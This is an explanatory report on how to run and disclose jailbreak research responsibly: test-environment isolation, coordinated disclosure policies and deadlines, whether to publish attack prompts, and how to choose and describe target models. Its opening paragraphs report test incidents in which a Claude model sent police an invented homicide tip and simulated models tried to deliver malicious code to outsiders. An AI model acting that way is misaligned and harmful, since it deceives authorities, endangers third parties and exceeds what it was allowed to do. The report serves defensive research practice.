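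The rule works only if testers know how exposed their target is. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had in fact connected it to the internet. This is particularly dangerous because a model may take actions in a supposed simulation that it would otherwise avoid. In another test, according to Bot Mutiny, a Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, and nobody detected and reported it for two months.

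*Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November 2026, tells organisations not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limited permissions, credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsals of an emergency shutdown. As a simple check before each study, researchers could try to reach an outside website from inside the test environment.

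### Do only live systems show the real risk?

Critics of this rule can reply that a safe test may give the wrong answer. Chat apps behave differently from the same models behind a paid interface, and an agent may behave differently if it detects a simulation. In simulated tests by Järviniemi and colleagues, 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs included a statement that its tool results were fabricated. The July incident came to light because it took place on the real internet.

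But the same simulated tests also reproduced the danger. The team wrote 100 scenarios in which a model had already failed at the hacking challenge it was given, and measured how often it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Mythos 5 stated that its tool results were fabricated in fewer than 10% of runs and raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2%, so its result is hard to explain by the model treating the situation as fake. A simulation could have exposed the problem without involving a real maintainer.

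Good behaviour in a simulation is less informative. Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, but newer Anthropic models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect an alignment test, so the team can't tell whether the improvement comes from better alignment or greater suspicion. Researchers can make the simulation more realistic, but good behaviour in it would still not justify giving the model unrestricted internet access.

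The institute also built those scenarios after the incident, when it knew what to look for. Live systems can reveal failures that nobody thought to simulate. This is a strong reason to monitor models already in use with their safeguards on, but a much weaker reason to connect a model without safeguards to strangers in order to find unexpected failures.

An outsider who wants to know whether a company's filters, account controls and hidden instructions work together usually has to test the live product, because they have no copy of the whole system. The safest version for other people uses the tester's own accounts and invented data, and ends at the first success. If the attack can't work without affecting somebody else, the tester needs that person's consent or a different experiment.

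## Who should be told about a flaw, and does it depend on the model?

The developer should usually hear about a flaw first, because nobody else can retrain the model or change the safeguards around it. Computer-security researchers do the same with ordinary software through coordinated disclosure, in which they privately tell whoever can fix a flaw and publish after an agreed or fixed delay. This works fairly well for a jailbreak of a closed model but less well for open-weight models, because nobody can update the copies that people have already downloaded.

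### How coordinated disclosure works in software

CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* sets out the usual steps. The agency collects a report, assesses it and works on a fix with the vendor, gives users time to install the fix, and then publishes an advisory with a CVE number that identifies the flaw. Finders and vendors can discuss a case on VINCE, a web platform at Carnegie Mellon University, home of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). Many cases need no coordinator. Before taking on a case, CERT/CC considers whether the flaw affects several vendors, whether the two sides need a mediator, and whether the finder wants to stay anonymous.

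Finders set a deadline because a vendor that receives a private report has little reason to hurry. If a vendor does not respond or will not agree to a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish the flaw 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, even if there is no patch.

The disclose.io bulletin *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes what can happen without that pressure. On 3 June the security firm Adversa AI told xAI about a flaw that let attackers steal a user's prompts and rough location through an AI agent. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no timetable. Adversa wrote again on 4 and 10 August, got no reply, and published on 20 August, eleven weeks after its first message. This is Adversa's account of events. If CISA had been handling the case and found xAI equally unresponsive, it could have published as early as 18 July.

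The right deadline depends partly on how likely somebody else is to find the same flaw. If that chance is 5% a month, it comes to about 14% over three months (1 − 0.95³), so a 90-day wait is fairly safe. If the chance is 30% a month, it reaches about 66% over three months (1 − 0.7³), so a 30-day wait is much safer than a 90-day one.

Anthropic says it is shortening its disclosure deadlines because its models find many bugs in other people's software and it increasingly sees others rediscover them. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious bugs and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made from 1 January 2027. Shorter deadlines are hard on the people who write the fixes. According to a June issue of *Policy Pulse*, by 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious bugs to maintainers, who had patched only 75 and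 asked the company to slow down.

These deadlines don't apply to jailbreaks of Claude. Anthropic tells other developers when it will publish their flaws, but doesn't give members of its own model safety bounty a date after which they may publish the flaws they find in its models. One possible defence is that a patch usually fixes a software bug permanently, while a variant of a jailbreak may still work after the original is fixed.

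### Why AI flaws fit badly

A software vendor can often find and replace the faulty code, but a developer who learns of a jailbreak can usually only make the attack less likely to succeed, by retraining the model or adding a classifier. The developer and the researcher who reported the jailbreak may then disagree about whether it is fixed. It can also be hard to tell which of the developer's teams should fix a flaw. Adversa argued that the flaw it reported was in the software around the agent, so a company that sends every "AI vulnerability" to its model-safety staff would have sent this one to the wrong people.

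Models from different companies often share a flaw. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks, one that worked on eight chatbot services and one that worked on seven, with almost the same wording on each. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek had 50 days' notice before CERT/CC published on 25 April 2025, while Meta had 38 days and X, for its chatbot Grok, had 17. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had changed their services to block the jailbreaks, but its record includes a vendor statement only from DeepSeek, so customers of the other companies can't tell from it whether their chatbot was fixed.

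Another difficulty, as DeepSeek's statement shows, is that people disagree about what counts as a flaw. The company called the finding "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not an architectural vulnerability. CERT/CC seems to take a broader view, since it had already published a vulnerability note about a jailbreak of a single product, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). Disagreement is even more likely over political bias or flattery, which some users may see as flaws and others may prefer. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) proposed a disclosure process for these problems as well as security holes.

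### How Transluce handles disclosure

The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, is one of the more detailed attempts to adapt software disclosure practice to AI. The policy, dated 27 August 2026, also meets a requirement of AEF-1, the standard for independent evaluators. It divides flaws into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws and treats them differently.

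A flaw counts as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious users could do concrete harm with it in the near term, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. Traditional security holes generally qualify, as do a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks and those that unlock offensive cyber or biological abilities. Transluce generally tells the developer first. It publishes within 60 days if the system is publicly available, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. If the flaw may transfer to other models, Transluce may also tell other developers and the companies that host the affected models.

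Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing findings about behavioural flaws, such as flattery, deception, manipulation, hate speech and bad handling of mental health. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it before publication, and whether secrecy would protect the public or just stop customers from choosing a safer product.

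Transluce's disclosure policy has several exceptions. Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help attackers, such as instructions for making dangerous biological materials. It may give no advance notice to a company that retaliates against researchers or has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor. This gives companies a reason to treat researchers well, but it puts their users at risk if a flaw becomes public before anyone has fixed it. When a developer has given Transluce special access, a non-disclosure agreement can also prevent Transluce from following its policy.

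Transluce may also withhold some working attacks to check whether a fix is real. Suppose a tester has 50 prompts that work and sends the developer 40. A month later all 40 fail, but eight of the other ten still work. The developer has probably blocked those 40 prompts without fixing the weakness behind them, which nobody would have noticed if the tester had sent all 50.

### The policy applied to four invented findings

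Transluce leaves itself room for judgement, so the table gives one reasonable reading of its policy.

| Invented finding | Category | Who hears first | What the tester publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak of a closed model | Security vulnerability | The developer | The flaw and some examples, within 60 days |
| Universal jailbreak of an open-weight model | Disputable | The developer and the main hosts | The flaw's existence, but probably not the working prompts |
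| Universal jailbreak shared by five companies' models | Security vulnerability | All five companies on the same day | The flaw and some examples, on one date for all five |
| Product that flatters vulnerable users | Behavioural flaw | The developer, briefly, or the public at once | Full results, including how often it happens |

The closed model is the easiest case because the developer controls every copy. Sixty days is also a realistic deadline when a classifier can address the flaw. Anthropic returned Fable 5 to the public with a new classifier 19 days after shutting it down. That was an emergency involving the company's main product, so a typical fix may take longer.

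#### The open-weight model

Transluce's policy lists universal jailbreaks among security vulnerabilities, but its definition also requires a feasible fix. When a model is open-weight, a company that hosts it can add a classifier, and the developer can train the next version to resist the attack, but neither can change the copies on other people's computers. A tester could therefore justify calling the jailbreak either a security vulnerability or a behavioural flaw. The choice matters because a security vulnerability normally comes with advance notice and a 60-day limit, while Transluce decides both case by case for a behavioural flaw.

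The tester should at least tell the developer and the largest hosts, since they can protect many users. Everyone else is harder to reach. Suppose the publisher's chatbot runs on a downloaded copy of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI can't update that copy and may not know it exists, so the publisher will probably learn of the jailbreak only from a public notice. The notice could name the affected versions and recommend adding a classifier, but leave out any working prompt.

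A disclosure deadline is also less useful for open-weight models. In software, it gives the vendor time to fix every copy before attackers learn the details. Hosts of an open-weight model may need a few weeks, but waiting longer than that protects almost nobody else.

#### The flaw that five companies share

When models from five companies share a flaw, their users aren't all safe until the slowest company fixes it. If each company has an 80% chance of fixing it within 60 days, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is about 33% (0.8⁵). Waiting for the last fix before publishing leaves users of the other four companies' models uninformed and gives every company less reason to hurry, but publishing on a fixed date exposes the users of any company that is late. A fixed date is probably still better, with researchers withholding the working prompts until the last company has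 fixed the flaw or clearly isn't going to.

Telling more companies also increases the risk of a leak. If each has a 5% chance of leaking the details early, the chance that at least one of five does is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). The tester can reduce this risk by sending every company a description and a few test prompts but not the full set of attacks. Telling only one company isn't a good alternative, because it may have little interest in warning its competitors.

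#### The product that flatters its users

Keeping a flaw secret does little good when the flaw is that a product flatters vulnerable users. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a chatbot agrees too readily with someone who has delusions, but that person's family could benefit greatly from knowing. Developers may also have no quick fix, since the tendency to flatter shows up across many conversations. The tester should therefore publish soon, though a few days' notice would let the developer correct factual mistakes or prepare support for users.

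The tester needs stronger evidence here than for a jailbreak, because one flattering reply proves very little. A useful report would state how often the product flatters simulated users and compare that rate with the rates for other products. If the examples come from real conversations, the tester has to remove personal information first.

### The 2025 proposal for reporting flaws

A tester who follows all this advice may still not know where to send the report. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a remedy in the paper *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Longpre and Appel summarise its main ideas in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The group wants legal protection for researchers and three other changes.

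- Researchers would use a standard flaw report. It would identify the system and the time of the test, explain how to reproduce the flaw, and name the policy that the behaviour violates. For harmful outputs, it would also give a statistical measure of how often they occur.
- Developers would run flaw bounties and reporting programs that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Researchers could submit reports anonymously and stay in contact while the developer works on a fix.
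- A Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone who could act on it, including data providers, model hosts, app developers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would set the delay before publication and handle requests for more time.

The center would be most useful for flaws that several models share, because a single researcher has little power to make five competing companies accept one date and may not know which apps contain the affected models. Even without a center, a standard form would help developers see at once whether a report concerns their own model version.

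### What researchers have built since

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 12 systems for reporting flaws and presents a new one, developed in consultation with 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the 12 let reporters stay anonymous, and eight coordinate with other organisations. The number of questions ranges from seven on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms ask whether the flaw is already public, although recipients say they need to know this to decide what is urgent. The survey also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.

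FLARE-AI, the group's own form, accepts any kind of flaw and has up to 30 questions, six of them required. It produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the models involved. By default it does not store the report, so the reporter can download it without sending it to anyone. Not storing reports reduces one of the main risks of a central system, that attackers might steal a collection of reports on unfixed flaws.

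FLARE-AI is not yet the proposed center. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced its release on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, calling it a demo that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. They estimated that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations by hand can take a day or more, so a system that delivered reports to all of them would save a careful researcher a lot of work. But FLARE-AI does not negotiate deadlines or settle disputes. It is also not yet known whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes, which the team lists as questions for future research.

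CERT/CC could do some of the negotiating. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI can pass reports to VINCE, where staff review them and, if they see a need, arrange disclosure with all the affected companies. Reporters who want CISA itself to act must now use a new platform, VINCE-NT, which CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* specifies for all reports to the agency after 17 November 2026.

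Bounties have advanced less evenly. OpenAI's public program now rewards reports of some safety flaws in agents but excludes ordinary jailbreaks. The NSA and partner agencies recommend that software suppliers have a public disclosure policy with a broad scope, but few AI bounties would meet that description.

### Does Gold Eagle accept jailbreaks?

Gold Eagle, the US government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, probably does not accept jailbreaks. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, directed the Treasury and other agencies to form a clearinghouse that coordinates scanning for "software vulnerabilities", checks them, and helps distribute patches. The government launched it in July. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, the Treasury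 houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA.

CISA describes Gold Eagle's purpose as handling "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting", which in practice means the many bugs that models such as Mythos find in ordinary software. A jailbreak is a flaw in an AI system, and often a person found it. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, quotes CISA's advice to keep using VINCE for "traditional vulnerability disclosure". A flaw in the code around a model, such as one that lets attackers steal data through an agent, would fit Gold Eagle better than a prompt that overcomes a model's refusals.

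Accounts differ on how VINCE and Gold Eagle connect. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* describes reports entering through VINCE and then going to Gold Eagle. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, relays a CISA statement that Gold Eagle screens reports and those that qualify become cases in VINCE. Jamison's version is probably more reliable because it comes from the agency. If Steptoe is right, a jailbreak sent to VINCE might reach Gold Eagle anyway.

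A tester with a jailbreak should therefore use the disclosure program rather than the clearinghouse. CISA lists AI among the technologies the program covers, and the law behind it defines a security vulnerability broadly enough to include anything that helps defeat a security control. CERT/CC's two notes from 2025 also show that it has handled jailbreaks.

Neither route guarantees a fix. The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* reports that nothing in the launch announcement suggests the clearinghouse can force a company to act. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC has too few analysts for a program of this size and that a central store of unpatched flaws is "a juicy target for adversaries". Jailbreak reports would have the same problems, since they share the same analysts and database. Dan Lorenc,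 who runs the security company Chainguard, expects people to use the clearinghouse only for flaws that need national coordination and to take other flaws to the vendor first.

### Should researchers publish the details of an attack?

Researchers can get most of the benefits of disclosure by publishing that a flaw exists, without publishing the prompts that exploit it. Users can then choose another product, businesses can add safeguards, and the developer comes under pressure to act. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws*, Longpre recalls that software companies once didn't want to hear about bugs either, but "we learned that sunlight is the best disinfectant".

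The best reason to publish more is that, without the prompts, other researchers can't repeat an experiment and may suspect that a lenient judge inflated the success rate. A small company that runs its own chatbot also needs real attacks to test it with. If criminals already have the technique, leaving it out of a paper mainly hurts defenders.

On the other hand, a working prompt lets people without skill or patience do what only an expert could do before, and nobody can take it back once it is published. It may also work on models released after the paper. The 11 jailbreaks that 0DIN got to work on Fable 5 were all in 0DIN's catalogue before the model was released.

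0DIN's results also offer some support for disclosure. Fewer of its jailbreaks worked on each new Claude model, and developers can train against attacks only if they know about them. But 0DIN's testing of Fable 5 ended early, and the decline may be due more to general improvements in Anthropic's safeguards than to knowledge of particular jailbreaks. Developers can also learn about an attack from a private report.

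For a closed model, a reasonable compromise is to publish the results first and the prompts later, once the developer has fixed the flaw and the tester has checked that the prompts no longer work on that model or similar ones. Until then, the tester can share the prompts privately with researchers who want to check the work.

That compromise fails for open-weight models because the prompts never stop working on old copies. Transluce singles out such models as a reason for withholding details. An attacker gains little from a jailbreak on their own copy, but it may also work on other people's products that run on the same model, such as the publisher's chatbot, where the attacker can't change the weights. The jailbreak may also transfer to closed models, as many of the attacks that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues developed on gpt-oss-120b did.

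The case for withholding details of an attack is strongest when it works on products that many companies run and may not maintain. The case is weaker for a small research model that nobody uses in a product, provided the tester has checked that the attack doesn't work on other models. Whether to publish the model's harmful answers is a separate question. A paper can show that a model gave dangerous biological instructions by reporting an expert's assessment, so readers don't need to see the instructions.

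### Should a tester tell a government first?

Researchers usually shouldn't report a flaw to a government, because a government can't fix the model. If officials take the flaw seriously, they will have to contact the developer anyway, and they may describe it less accurately than the researchers would. They may also act on a finding before anyone has compared the model with others, as happened after Amazon's report on Fable 5.

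A government may also want to use a flaw itself. US agencies use the Vulnerability Equities Process to decide whether to reveal a software flaw or keep it secret for purposes such as espionage. CISA states that flaws reported through its disclosure program do not go through this process. That is a reason to use the program rather than an informal contact at another agency, where a tester might have no such assurance.

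Some findings justify going to the authorities early. If a model produces sexual images of children, even keeping or sending the evidence may be a crime. FLARE-AI asks about such images at the start and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities without accepting the material. A tester may also reasonably contact a government if the developer ignores a serious report, has threatened researchers, or can't act quickly enough to prevent an attack already under way. If several companies share a flaw, CISA or CERT/CC can coordinate from the start.

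Deciding whom to tell is harder when a flaw threatens national security. A jailbreak that helps people make biological weapons could hurt people who have never used the product, so the developer's wish for privacy shouldn't decide who is told. Officials may also know whether a particular answer is dangerous, which a tester often can't judge. These are reasons to inform the government as well as the developer. Telling both on the same day takes almost no extra time and lets the developer start on a fix while officials assess the risk.

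Developers sometimes have a duty to tell the authorities. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and fuller details within 72 hours. It is unclear whether a jailbreak would count. In the United States, the June order set up a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to some models for up to 30 days before release. *Policy Pulse* objected that this makes it normal for AI companies to give the government early notice but does nothing for people who defend other computer systems.

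A tester who contacts a government can limit what they share. Officials deciding whether to step in need to know which model is affected, what it helped with, how often the attack worked and whether other models have the same flaw. They need the working prompt only if they plan to test the model themselves.

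## How should a study choose its targets and explain the choice?

Researchers can choose targets by writing down the claim they hope to make and working out which models they would have to test to justify it. Suppose a university group with $2,000 to spend hopes to conclude that "current AI models are easier to jailbreak late in a long conversation than at the start."

To support the words "than at the start", the group needs a control, so it must put every request to every model both in a fresh conversation and after a long, harmless one. "Current" rules out models from 2023. The unqualified term "AI models" covers open-weight and closed models from many companies, so the group can't test only one company's models. The sentence isn't about agents or chat apps, so the group can use paid interfaces and downloaded copies, which expose fewer outsiders to harm than a live product. To explain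 the weakness instead of measuring how common it is, the group would need a model's weights, and one open-weight model might be enough.

### Three scopes compared

The group plans to use 200 requests, each with five tries in a fresh conversation and five in a long one, which makes 2,000 calls per model. It assumes a reply costs 6 cents from a closed model and 1 cent from an open-weight one, plus another cent for an automated judge. Because judges can err differently on different models, a person also checks 200 replies from each model. At two minutes per reply and $30 an hour, that adds $200 per model.

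| Scope | Calls | Assumed cost | Permission needed | Strongest claim if every model shows the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One famous closed model | 2,000 | $340 | From its developer | This version had the weakness when reached through this interface |
| Four open-weight models | 8,000 | $960 | Usually none, after a check of each licence | All four had the weakness when run without a company's added filters |
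| Three closed and three open-weight models, from six companies | 12,000 | $1,740 | From three developers, and from any gateway | All six had the weakness, so it is not peculiar to one company or to one kind of release |

Testing the famous model alone would be cheapest, and it would provide enough evidence to warn that model's users. The four open-weight models are the easiest for another team to retest. Only the mixed set comes close to supporting the claim the group hopes to make.

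Even finding the weakness in all six models would not justify a claim about all current models, so "all six models we tested" is the safer wording. If a share *s* of current models has the weakness, the chance that six models drawn at random all have it is *s*⁶, which falls below 5% when *s* is less than about 0.61. The group could therefore be fairly confident that at least 61% of current models have the weakness. If it tested four models and all had the weakness, the figure would be 47%. Both figures assume a random draw. The group did not choose its models at random, and related models tend to share weaknesses, so the evidence is weaker than these figures.

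The mixed set leaves $260 for failed calls, which is worth having because Franco ran out of credit partway through a campaign. If costs rose further, the group should reduce the number of tries before dropping any companies. Going from five tries to three would save $216 and lose some precision, while dropping a closed model would save $340 but lose a third of the evidence about closed models.

Timm and colleagues saved money in another way. Running all 1,500 of their jailbreaks on 360 requests and four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so they screened the jailbreaks on small samples and used the full set only for those that did well. Screening suits a search for strong attacks, but it would not help this group, which wants to measure one weakness on every model.

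### From the plan to the result

The university group should fix its rule for choosing models before it tests any. Otherwise it could try ten models, find the weakness in six, and report only those six. Timm and colleagues tested the latest flagship model from each of four leading companies. When three of the companies released newer models between the two rounds of testing, the team tested those too and still reported the older results. Another team applying the same rule would get nearly the same list, though "leading" leaves some room for judgement. The university group decides to test the most widely used current model from each of six companies, according to a public ranking on a date set in advance.

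Suppose two of the three closed-model developers give permission and the third never answers. The group could test the third model anyway and risk losing its account, but it decides to exclude the model and say why. Leaving it out may bias the result, because a company that ignores researchers may also be less careful with its safeguards.

After testing the five remaining models, the group concludes that "four of five current models, from five companies, were easier to jailbreak late in a long conversation." The fifth, a closed model, shows no clear change. This conclusion is narrower than the group's original sentence but more useful, because other researchers can ask what the fifth developer did differently.

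### What to report

How a study measures success still matters. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight known attacks on three small open-weight models. One attack, which translates requests into less widely spoken languages, succeeded in 96.0% of cases when the judge only checked that standard refusal phrases were missing, but in 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. On one of the models, 31 of 50 replies only translated the request back into English.

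They also tried 50 harmful requests on Llama 2 without a jailbreak, sending each one 100 times. The stricter judge counted at least one success on half of the requests, compared with none when the team sent each request only once. A control therefore needs as many tries as the attack, or researchers will credit the attack with successes that came from repetition.

Nguyen and colleagues end with a list of records that another team would need to reproduce a study, and they acknowledge that their own study may lack some of them. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the main conferences on language processing, also makes authors complete a checklist and can reject papers that systematically ignore it. USENIX required an ethics appendix for its 2026 security conference. For the 2027 conference, it says machine-learning papers should describe the attacker, the parts of the system under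 attack, and how general and practical the attack is.

The table lists what a paper should say about its targets, and how far these rules already ask for it.

| Item | Why it matters | Existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version, settings and test dates | A developer can change a model or its safeguards without changing the name | ACL Rolling Review asks for versions and settings, but not dates |
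| Access route, including any gateway | The same model can behave differently by another route | Nguyen and colleagues ask what the attacker could access or change; no rule mentions gateways |
| Safeguards that were active | A result without classifiers says little about a product that has them | USENIX covers this in part, through the description of the system under attack |
| Permission held | Readers learn what limits the developer set, and whether others can repeat the test | USENIX expects authors to have weighed any breach of terms; ACL Rolling Review asks about licences and terms |
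| Models considered and left out, with reasons | Readers can check for selective reporting | None |
| Comparison set | A claim that one model is worse needs the same test on others | Nguyen and colleagues ask for matched controls, but not for other models |
| Funding and conflicts of interest | A funder or employer may gain from the result | USENIX asks for both in the final paper |
| Who was notified, and when | Readers can tell whether the developer has had time to respond | USENIX asks whom the authors told and what came of it |

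Many papers omit even basic details of their evaluations. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras, 2026) found that, among papers evaluating language models in applied fields with full text available, only 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models, 21.2% said whether reasoning was on or off. Most of the papers were not about jailbreaks, so reporting rates in jailbreak research may differ.

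Timm and colleagues first screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning and ran the other models at higher settings. Less reasoning usually makes a model easier to break, so the difference in settings can't explain why those two did better. Readers can follow that argument only because the team published the settings.

Outside researchers who cannot tell which safeguards were active should say so and report what they did see, such as the number of empty replies or notices that another model had answered. Permission can also be awkward to discuss, because researchers who admit to breaking a company's terms may lose their accounts. USENIX lets authors leave out some or all of their reasons for breaking terms of service. A paper can still state whether the developer authorised the test, as Franco's does.

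Non-financial interests can be worth stating too. For example, Franco's study used a red-teaming toolkit built by Franco's own laboratory, and the paper discloses this on its first page.

The rules on notification are getting looser. In 2026 USENIX could reject a paper if its authors had not notified the developer before submitting it and gave no convincing reason. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for the 2027 conference, makes the ethics appendix optional, though strongly encouraged. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every paper, but the organisers want to save detailed analysis for research with new or substantial risks. An optional appendix is reasonable for routine work, but authors who attack a live commercial model should still write one.

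Other rules leave it largely to reviewers to judge the choice of target. NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) treat red-teaming as research involving people, so the mandatory checks for it are ethics approval and fair pay. However, they ask reviewers of every paper to consider its claims about its evaluation and to reward honesty about limitations.

Developers have a more specific standard for their own reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) covers tests of chemical and biological abilities and gives a report one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports against this standard. Reviewers of jailbreak papers could grade the eight items above in the same way. A paper that named a model's version but not the test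 dates would get half a point for the first item.

Checklists work better when readers can see the answers. EMNLP began publishing authors' checklist answers with accepted papers in 2025, and its sister conferences are to follow, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*. Readers can then compare what authors told reviewers about the limits of their work with what they wrote in the abstract.

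### A good scope statement and a poor one

The university group could describe its study like this:

> We tested five models from five companies between 5 and 16 October 2026. We reached closed models A and B through their developers' APIs, with permission, but do not know which classifiers protected them. We ran open-weight models D, E and F ourselves, without added filters. The appendix gives exact versions. We left out model C because its developer did not answer us. We tested only English text, not chat apps or agents. Four models were easier to jailbreak late in a long conversation, while B showed no clear change. We notified all five developers on 19 October. No AI company funded this work.

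Or like this:

> We show that frontier AI models are vulnerable in long conversations. We tested several leading systems, both open and commercial, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. Current safeguards are inadequate.

Both statements describe the same experiment. Someone who uses model B would learn from the good statement that the weakness did not show up there, while "across the board" in the poor one would mislead them. "Several leading systems" could mean three models or ten, and could hide that one is missing. In the poor statement's last sentence, the group judges the models' safeguards, but it could not see them on two of the models and ran the other three without them.

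If an abstract has no room for the full statement, it can still use the phrase "four of five models from five companies", which is about as short as "frontier AI models across the board".

### Conclusions wider than their targets

Gringras estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts in the audit drew conclusions about "AI" as a category rather than about particular models. A reader can check whether a study's main conclusion is too broad by replacing its noun with the list of targets and asking whether the evidence supports only the narrower version.

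*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* is a useful case because it reports its methods and limits in unusual detail. The subtitle and the first sentence of the abstract make clear that every target is Anthropic's, but the paper concludes that "even the best, most-tested frontier models remain reliably breakable". A conclusion that named the targets would say that three Anthropic models were breakable through one gateway. The paper also calls for attention from "both developers", although the study covers only one. It explains why some attacks are missing for some models, but not why it tested no other company's models.

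Franco could reply that these are some of the best-protected models available, so weaker ones would probably fail too. This argument is reasonable, and FAR.AI's tests support it for Fable 5 in the areas they covered. But the three Claude models failed on different topics, so a model that is weaker overall might still be stronger on one of those topics. The argument therefore gives a reason to test other companies' models but cannot replace those tests.

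A paper's conclusion can also describe safeguards that differ from those in the experiment. Franco's conclusion describes the models as tested "in hardened configurations", although the study left out the filters and monitoring of a finished product.

A third kind of overreach is to treat the success rate of attacks as the rate of harmful outputs in ordinary use. The study's rates are shares of attack attempts, and most users aren't attacking anything. Franco's warning that, with millions of interactions a day, success rates like these mean a "steady, reproducible stream of harmful outputs" is an example. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day and one in 10,000 is an attack like those in the study. At Fable 5's rate of 2.72%, about 27 of those 1,000 attacks would succeed, whereas applying the rate to every conversation would give 272,000 harmful outputs.

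A conclusion about "current" models can also become too broad, because the models age while the paper is in preparation. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measured the time from the release of the newest model family named in a study to the study's publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in the second quarter of 2026. A paper can stay accurate by saying "models available in October 2026" instead of "today's models," which may be wrong by the time the paper appears.

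Authors can discuss wider possibilities if they label them as such. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful replies less likely without ruling them out. Their evidence from repeated requests comes from one small model released in 2023, and they call the idea a hypothesis for further study. They also write that their three open-weight models and 50 requests cannot show how the findings apply to deployed systems. If a paper's conclusion goes beyond the models it tested, a reviewer can ask for wording like this or for more targets. Rewording is free, whereas by the university group's figures each extra closed model would cost $340 and require another permission.
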